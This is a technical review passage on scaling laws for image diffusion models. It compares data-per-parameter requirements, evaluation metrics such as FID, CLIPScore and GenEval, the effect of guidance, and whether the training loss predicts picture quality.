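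The batch-size rule also helps to interpret Abra. Under this rule, the best batch size grows as D^0.81 × N^0.19, so it should double when the model and its training data both double. Chickering and colleagues scaled the batch this way, so their batch sizes are less likely to have distorted their result.

The driving-video study by Besnier and colleagues covers the widest range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters in more than 200 runs. With the number of training clips fixed, the loss above its floor fell as N^(−0.21), where N is the number of parameters. With model size fixed, it fell much faster as the number of clips processed grew, with an average exponent of −0.74. They conclude that training longer is the quickest way to improve a given model, but that larger models are still needed for larger budgets.

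In the Chinchilla formula, those two exponents would give an a of about 0.78, far above any other careful estimate. The exponent of 0.74 is more likely to be wrong. Each model's curve covered a short range of training and was fitted with its own floor, and a floor that is slightly too high makes the fitted exponent too large. The exponent for compute, 0.154, is more believable and is close to Chimera's 0.16 for images.

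Besnier and colleagues also used their laws to forecast the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters. The forecast was 0.0753 and the result was 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. But much of that loss is the fitted floor of 0.0522. Above the floor, the loss was about 12% higher than forecast, and by their own law, less than half the compute should have been enough to reach it. They attribute the shortfall to a cut in the learning rate, which they needed to keep training stable.

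### Why the tokens are not equal units

If images and diffusion raised the data requirement independently, their effects would multiply. Pixels need 10 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter as text, and diffusion raises the figure for text by a factor of 4 to 12. Together they would raise it to between 800 and 4,800 tokens per parameter, but the measured values for image diffusion are only about 80 to 200.

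Part of the explanation is that the amount of data a token represents varies between models. 1,024 tokens represent a 32-by-32-pixel image in Yan and colleagues' models, a 512-by-512-pixel image (256 times as many pixels) in Abra, and about 730 words in a language model. Henighan and colleagues could have divided their token counts by three without changing the images by using one token for all three colours.

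Tokens also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Yan and colleagues point out that the word "cat" stands for an animal with fur and whiskers that meows, while a single pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. The 2020 fits allow a rough comparison. At 1 PF-day, the loss of a model of 32-pixel images was only 0.14 nats per token above the floor of 2.21, which no model could get below. The same study's law for text gives a language model with that budget a loss of about 2.6 nats, roughly 0.8 to 0.9 above later estimates of the floor for text. If a model can learn less from each token, it makes sense that a model of a given size needs more of them.

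A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains more than a single pixel does, which lowers the token count for image diffusion. Each compressed code in the 2020 study also contains more than a pixel, so the codes allow the closest to an equal comparison. Models that predicted these codes one at a time needed about 180 to 210 tokens per parameter at 1 PF-day, much the same as Abra needed using diffusion on patches. Image data alone therefore seem enough to explain the high requirement, and diffusion may add little when the data are images. This reading is tentative because the 2020 models were not as well tuned and each code covered at most 4 by 4 pixels.

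Counting data in whole pictures removes much of the remaining difference. The best number of pictures per parameter is about 0.4 for Yan and colleagues' pixel models (thumbnails), 0.3 for Chimera (256 pixels a side), and 0.2 for Abra (512 pixels a side).

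## Whether image quality follows the loss

A lower denoising loss is useful to developers of image models only if it leads to better pictures. Researchers judge pictures with automatic scores and, less often, with human raters. Most of these measures improve smoothly with compute, as the loss does. But the best model size for a given compute budget differs from one measure to another, and the measures also depend on settings that developers choose after training.

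### What the scores measure

To calculate FID, researchers run real and generated pictures through Inception, an image classifier, and record 2,048 numbers, or features, for each picture. They then compare the two collections by the averages of the features and by how the features vary, separately and together. With a single feature, the formula would be

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and r and g stand for real and generated. If the real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 0.5 and 0.8, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. A perfect match gives zero.

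Real and generated pictures can differ even when FID is zero, because FID compares only the means and variation of their features. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the real pictures and 1 in the other half. Generated pictures whose values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would get an FID of zero, even though most of their values never occur in real pictures. FID also does not measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Its value depends on the network that supplies the features. Liang and colleagues used CLIP instead of Inception, so their FID values are not comparable with the usual ones.

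KID (Kernel Inception Distance) uses the same features as FID, but compares the average similarity of pictures within each collection with the average similarity between the two collections. Because it doesn't reduce the features to means and variation, it can detect differences in the shape of the distribution that FID misses.

CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the two lists. It measures composition only roughly, since "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" contain the same words and can get nearly the same score for the same picture. CLIPScore can also disagree with FID. When Liang and colleagues compared diffusion training setups, one had a slightly higher CLIPScore than another (0.264 against 0.263)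 but a 10% worse FID (44.1 against 40.1).

GenEval tests composition directly, using object detectors to check that a picture contains the objects described in the prompt, in the right positions. The overall score is the average of six categories, so models with the same score can differ widely within a category. Ge and colleagues report that Chimera and the image model FLUX.1-dev both score 0.82 overall, but Chimera gets 0.85 for counting and FLUX.1-dev gets 0.75. GenEval doesn't measure beauty or realism, so an ugly picture can pass if the detector finds the right objects.

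Human-preference scores such as ImageReward and HPSv2.1 come from networks trained to predict how people judge generated pictures. They are much cheaper than new human ratings, but they reflect the tastes of the original raters. They also rate each picture separately, so they don't penalize a model for drawing nearly the same attractive picture for every request.

### How guidance changes the scores

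Nearly all these scores depend on guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt during generation. In training, developers hide the caption from a fraction of the examples (10% in the Liang, Chimera and Abra studies), so the network learns to predict the velocity with or without one. At each step of generation, the program gets both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

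v = v_without + w × (v_with − v_without)

With a guidance scale w of 1, the program uses the prediction with the caption unchanged. If the network predicts 0.2 for a number in the image without the caption and 0.5 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. High guidance usually makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, while low guidance keeps their variety closer to that of the real data. Guidance roughly doubles the computation needed to generate an image, because the network runs twice at every step.

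Guidance can greatly improve a model's FID without further training. *FiTv2* (2024) lists an FID of 9.62 for the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 without guidance and 2.27 with it.

The best scale also differs between models. Chickering and colleagues found that it falls as models get larger and as they train for longer, probably because a stronger model needs less help to follow the prompt. A single setting for all models can therefore rank them wrongly. In this invented example, the smaller model does best at a scale of 4 and the larger one at 2.5:

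| Guidance scale | FID of the smaller model | FID of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 22.8 |
| Each model's best | 20.0 | 16.0 |

At a guidance scale of 4, the smaller model appears better, although the larger one makes better pictures when each uses its own best scale. Chickering and colleagues therefore tried a range of scales for every model and every score. This is the fairest comparison, but a model's best FID and best CLIPScore may come from different scales, so a single set of pictures may not achieve both.

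Guidance seems to affect the slope of a scaling law less than it affects the ranking of two similar models. Liang and colleagues found that FID followed a straight line on logarithmic axes at all four guidance scales they tried, from 2.5 to 10. Chickering and colleagues refitted their laws at each fixed guidance scale and got stable exponents, apart from a mild decline at high guidance for two scores that use CLIP.

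### Early studies of size and quality

Peebles and Xie (2022) gave the first systematic evidence that larger diffusion transformers make better pictures, in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. They varied the size of the network and the size of the patches that serve as tokens, trained every model for 400,000 updates, and plotted FID against the compute of one forward pass. Models that used more compute per pass had a lower FID, whether the extra compute came from a larger network or from smaller patches.

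"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" emphasizes compute rather than parameter count, and two of its models show why. DiT-B/4 is twice as wide as DiT-S/2, so its layers have about four times as many parameters. But its patches are twice as large in each direction, so it processes a quarter as many tokens. The two models use about the same compute per pass and have about the same FID.

Every model made the same number of updates, so those with more compute per pass also received more training compute in total. Peebles and Xie partly addressed this by also plotting FID against total training compute. Small models that kept training eventually became less efficient than larger models trained for fewer steps. The same pattern underlies compute-optimal laws for language models, but Peebles and Xie did not fit a rule for the best model size.

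Li and colleagues at Amazon, whose caption study also compared datasets, trained text-to-image networks with 0.4 billion to 4 billion parameters. Most were U-Nets, an older design that processes a picture at several levels of detail. They trained every network on the same 250 million images, with the same text encoder and batches of 2,048, for up to 600,000 updates. Their main score was again TIFA, using questions a language model wrote about some 4,000 prompts.

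The network's design mattered as much as its size. The U-Net from Stable Diffusion XL, with 2.4 billion parameters, reached a TIFA score of 0.82 in a sixth as many updates as the 0.9-billion-parameter U-Net from Stable Diffusion 2, and with half the compute. Widening the older network to 2.2 billion parameters only halved the number of updates it needed, and each update took about 2.5 times the compute. A narrow version of the newer network, with 0.4 billion parameters, still beat the older one. Another version, with 45% fewer parameters than the full network, did about as well because its layers were better placed.

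Li and colleagues fitted two laws to the best scores:

S = 0.47 × C^0.02 and S = 0.77 × N^0.11

C is training compute in billions of operations. With N in billions of parameters, the formula gives the 2.4-billion-parameter model a score of 0.85, close to the 0.84 it reached. The paper gives N in millions, but the formula would then give 1.8 on a scale that ends at 1. Doubling the parameters raises the predicted score by 8%, while doubling the compute raises it by only 1.4%.

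The law for N would reach a perfect score at about 11 billion parameters, so it must fail before that size. The largest networks may already have been close to the ceiling, since the one with 4.1 billion parameters scored only slightly higher than the 2.4-billion one during training. Li and colleagues concluded that scores like TIFA can show only limited gains from further scaling. A flat curve on such a benchmark could therefore mean that the benchmark is too easy rather than that the model has stopped improving.

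In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Esser, Kulal and colleagues compared the loss itself with human judgements. They trained models of several sizes for 500,000 updates on 256-pixel images. To get a steadier measurement of the loss, they averaged it over evenly spaced timesteps, leaving out the last, where the input is pure noise. The loss fell smoothly as model size and training time increased. It was highly correlated with scores on GenEval and a similar composition benchmark, and with human raters' choices between pairs of images. Their largest model, with 38 layers, beat the leading open and proprietary systems of the time in human ratings.

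This is the best direct evidence that the loss tracks what people like, but the test was fairly easy. Within one family of models, almost everything improves with size and training time, so any two measures of quality will be highly correlated. A harder test would change something that might improve one measure and worsen the other. Li and colleagues' synthetic captions had this kind of mixed effect on the scores, raising TIFA and ImageReward but making FID worse.

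### When a smaller model wins

In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Mei, Tu, Delbracio and colleagues (2024) compared text-to-image models ranging from 39 million to 5 billion parameters. For the same amount of compute at generation time, the smaller models frequently made better images than the larger ones. The pattern also held with other sampling methods and for distilled models, which are trained a second time to generate images in fewer steps.

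The small model does better at the smaller budget because it can take more steps. The compute needed to make an image is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of steps, so a 500-million-parameter model can take 40 steps with the compute that a 2-billion-parameter model needs for 10. Each step follows the predicted direction in a straight line, and 10 long steps can stray far from the true path even if every prediction is good. Liang and colleagues found that about 25 steps were enough for their models. If that holds here, the small model takes enough steps and the large one takes too few. With five times the compute, both could take enough steps, and the larger model should make better images because its predictions are better. Esser and colleagues found that larger models need fewer steps, which narrows the small model's advantage but doesn't necessarily remove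 it.

This is consistent with a training law, which gives the model with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't account for inference compute. Mei and colleagues fixed inference compute instead.

Developers pay for the compute used in both training and generation. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion image tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Generating one 512-pixel picture in 50 steps with guidance takes 100 passes through the model, each using 2 × 10⁹ operations for each of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs in total. After about 6 million pictures, generation has used as much compute as training. (This rough estimate leaves out attention, the text encoder and the decoder.) A popular service could pass that number quickly, so its developer would have good reason to train a smaller model for longer than would be optimal under the training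 law.

### Fitted laws for image quality

Liang and colleagues fitted a law to the FID of their best model at each compute budget:

FID = 2.2566 × 10⁶ × C^(−0.234)

Halving FID takes about 19 times the compute (2^(1/0.234)). The formula gives an FID of 237 at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 91 at 6 × 10¹⁸ and 25 at 1.5 × 10²¹. The last figure was a forecast far beyond the fitted range, and the model trained at that budget had an FID very close to it.

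By the same study's law for the loss, halving the loss would take about 100 billion times the compute. The two laws describe the same models, so dividing their exponents, 0.234 / 0.0273, shows that FID falls roughly as the 8.6th power of the loss. A 1% lower loss goes with an 8% lower FID. FID most likely falls faster because the loss has a floor above zero, while the ideal FID is zero. A small percentage change in the total loss can be a large change in the part above the floor. Extra compute can therefore improve the pictures noticeably even when a diffusion model's loss curve is very flat.

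Guidance lowered DiT-XL/2's FID by a factor of 4.2. If the exponent in Liang and colleagues' law applied to that model, achieving the same reduction through training would take nearly 500 times the compute. The comparison is rough because their FID uses different features, but it shows how easily a change in the generation settings could outweigh the effect of scale.

On COCO photographs, FID was higher but still followed a power law. The gap between the two FIDs widened as compute grew, while the gap between the two losses stayed about the same. Taking 50 sampling steps instead of 35 shifted the line but left it straight. GenEval, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores also improved along power laws, though GenEval's cannot do so indefinitely because its maximum is 1.

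Chickering and colleagues generated 50,000 images for every FID measurement and 25,000 for every other score. Each score fitted a power law with a floor, or a ceiling for CLIPScore. The data were not enough to determine the floor for KID, and a pure power law gave an exponent of about 0.11. At that rate, halving KID would take about 550 times the compute, so the rate of improvement depends heavily on which score is used.

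### Different scores, different best models

Chickering and colleagues used the same method as for the loss to find the best number of tokens per parameter according to each score, and their results ranged from 121 to 294. The best ratio also changed with compute for every score. The last two columns below follow from the exponents they fitted. CMMD, DMMD and KDD compare sets of images by similarity, as KID does, but use features from CLIP or from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images.

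| Measure | Features from | Best tokens per parameter | Change in that ratio with 10 times the compute | Exponent a for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 | −13% | 0.53 |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 | −26% | 0.57 |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | −11% | 0.53 |
| FID | Inception | 182 | +32% | 0.44 |
| KID | Inception | 257 | +32% | 0.44 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | −28% | 0.57 |
| Loss | none | about 200 | about 0 | 0.50 |

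With 100 times the compute, a developer who cares only about FID should use 13 times the data and 7.6 times the parameters. For CMMD, these two multipliers are nearly swapped. In the middle of the tested range, the best ratio of data to parameters is much lower for FID than for CMMD, but on these trends the two would be equal at about six times that budget, and FID's would be higher beyond it. Chickering and colleagues conclude that no single metric can define compute optimality.

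The best model sizes differ less than the range of ratios suggests. At a fixed budget, the best size varies as the inverse square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 121 implies a model only 1.6 times as large as a ratio of 294 does. Some of the differences could also be noise, since evaluation noise alone gave the loss a range of 180 to 270, which contains the ratios for both FID and KID. The ratios for the DINOv2 scores are close to each other and more clearly below the ratio for the loss. The exponents deserve more caution, because they come from five model sizes and six budgets.

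The network that supplies the features doesn't explain the pattern either. CLIPScore and CMMD both use CLIP, but their best ratios differ by almost a factor of two. CLIPScore compares each image with its caption, while CMMD compares whole collections of images. A developer choosing between them would need to know which comparison matters more to users.

### Recognizing images takes less data

A diffusion model also learns features that help to recognize objects. To measure how useful these features are, Chickering and colleagues froze each Abra model, fed it ImageNet photographs with light or heavy noise added, and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the activity of one layer at a time. If such a basic classifier can identify the object, the network must already have separated the categories. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and at a timestep of about 0.7, where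 the picture is quite noisy.

At any fixed number of tokens per parameter, the best accuracy followed a tight scaling law in compute. But the best number of tokens per parameter was much lower for recognition than for generation. One plausible reason is that naming a dog requires far less detail than drawing its fur. In Yan and colleagues' pixel models, recognition also needed less data per parameter, about an eighth as much as filling in half a picture.

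The best ratio for recognition rose steadily with compute, while the ratio for generation stayed near 200. Chickering and colleagues estimate that the two will meet at about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, with a model of 6 billion parameters. That is about five times their largest budget, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing. If it does, larger models trained at 200 tokens per parameter would have too little data for recognition. (The paper states that such models would no longer be undertrained for it, which seems to reverse the direction of its own trend.)

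### Whether to trust the loss or the pictures

Ge and colleagues argue that developers should use the diffusion loss to study pretraining, and use FID, GenEval and similar scores to evaluate the finished model. As long as the objective and the treatment of noise stay fixed, the loss does not depend on the sampling method, the guidance scale or later tuning, all of which can change FID without changing what the model learned in pretraining.

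They also argue that the loss has a meaning similar to that of a language model's loss. Removing noise reveals a picture's layout first, then its shapes, then its texture. Predicting each level of detail from the coarser ones resembles predicting the next word from a longer and longer context. The analogy makes the loss a sensible measure of what a model has learned, but it doesn't determine how much weight each level of detail should get, and viewers may give some levels far more weight than the training loss does.

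Benchmark results give some support for distrusting the scores of finished models. Chimera, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image-Turbo all score 0.82 on GenEval, but Ge and colleagues trained Chimera for the equivalent of about 600 days on a single H100 processor and put Z-Image-Turbo's training at about 12,400 days. The models also differ in design, data and later tuning, and readers can tell almost nothing from the shared score about how any of these contributed.

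People use diffusion models to make pictures, which is the first reason to judge the models by their pictures rather than their loss. Training measures errors on noised versions of real images, one step at a time. In generation, the network works from its own earlier output, so small errors can build up. Guidance then magnifies the difference between two predictions, which the loss never measures. The Abra loss also gives so little weight to the least noisy timesteps that a model could draw poor fine texture with almost no increase in its loss. Chickering and colleagues therefore warn that a low loss does not necessarily mean good pictures.

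Some of the most important design choices also can't be made by comparing losses. Liang and colleagues trained a small model with timesteps drawn evenly, then again with more timesteps drawn from the middle of the range, and FID improved from 44.8 to 36.3. The two training losses average over different timesteps, so comparing them would not have shown which setup was better. Comparing losses doesn't show which of two models is better when they use different image encoders, either.

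Within one training recipe, the loss has predicted image quality well. Liang and colleagues compared two architectures trained with the same objective, and the one whose loss fell faster with compute also had the faster-falling FID. Measuring the loss also takes less compute than generating 50,000 pictures at several guidance scales. The loss is probably the better guide for choosing model size and data within a fixed recipe, but a change to the recipe itself needs a test on pictures.

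Ideally, the judges in that test would be people. Liang and colleagues used networks that imitate human preferences, Chickering and colleagues used automatic scores, and Ge and colleagues fitted their laws to the loss alone. None of the three fitted a law to human ratings, so the best number of tokens per parameter for human viewers is still unknown. Chickering and colleagues call for more work on how their scores relate to human preferences.
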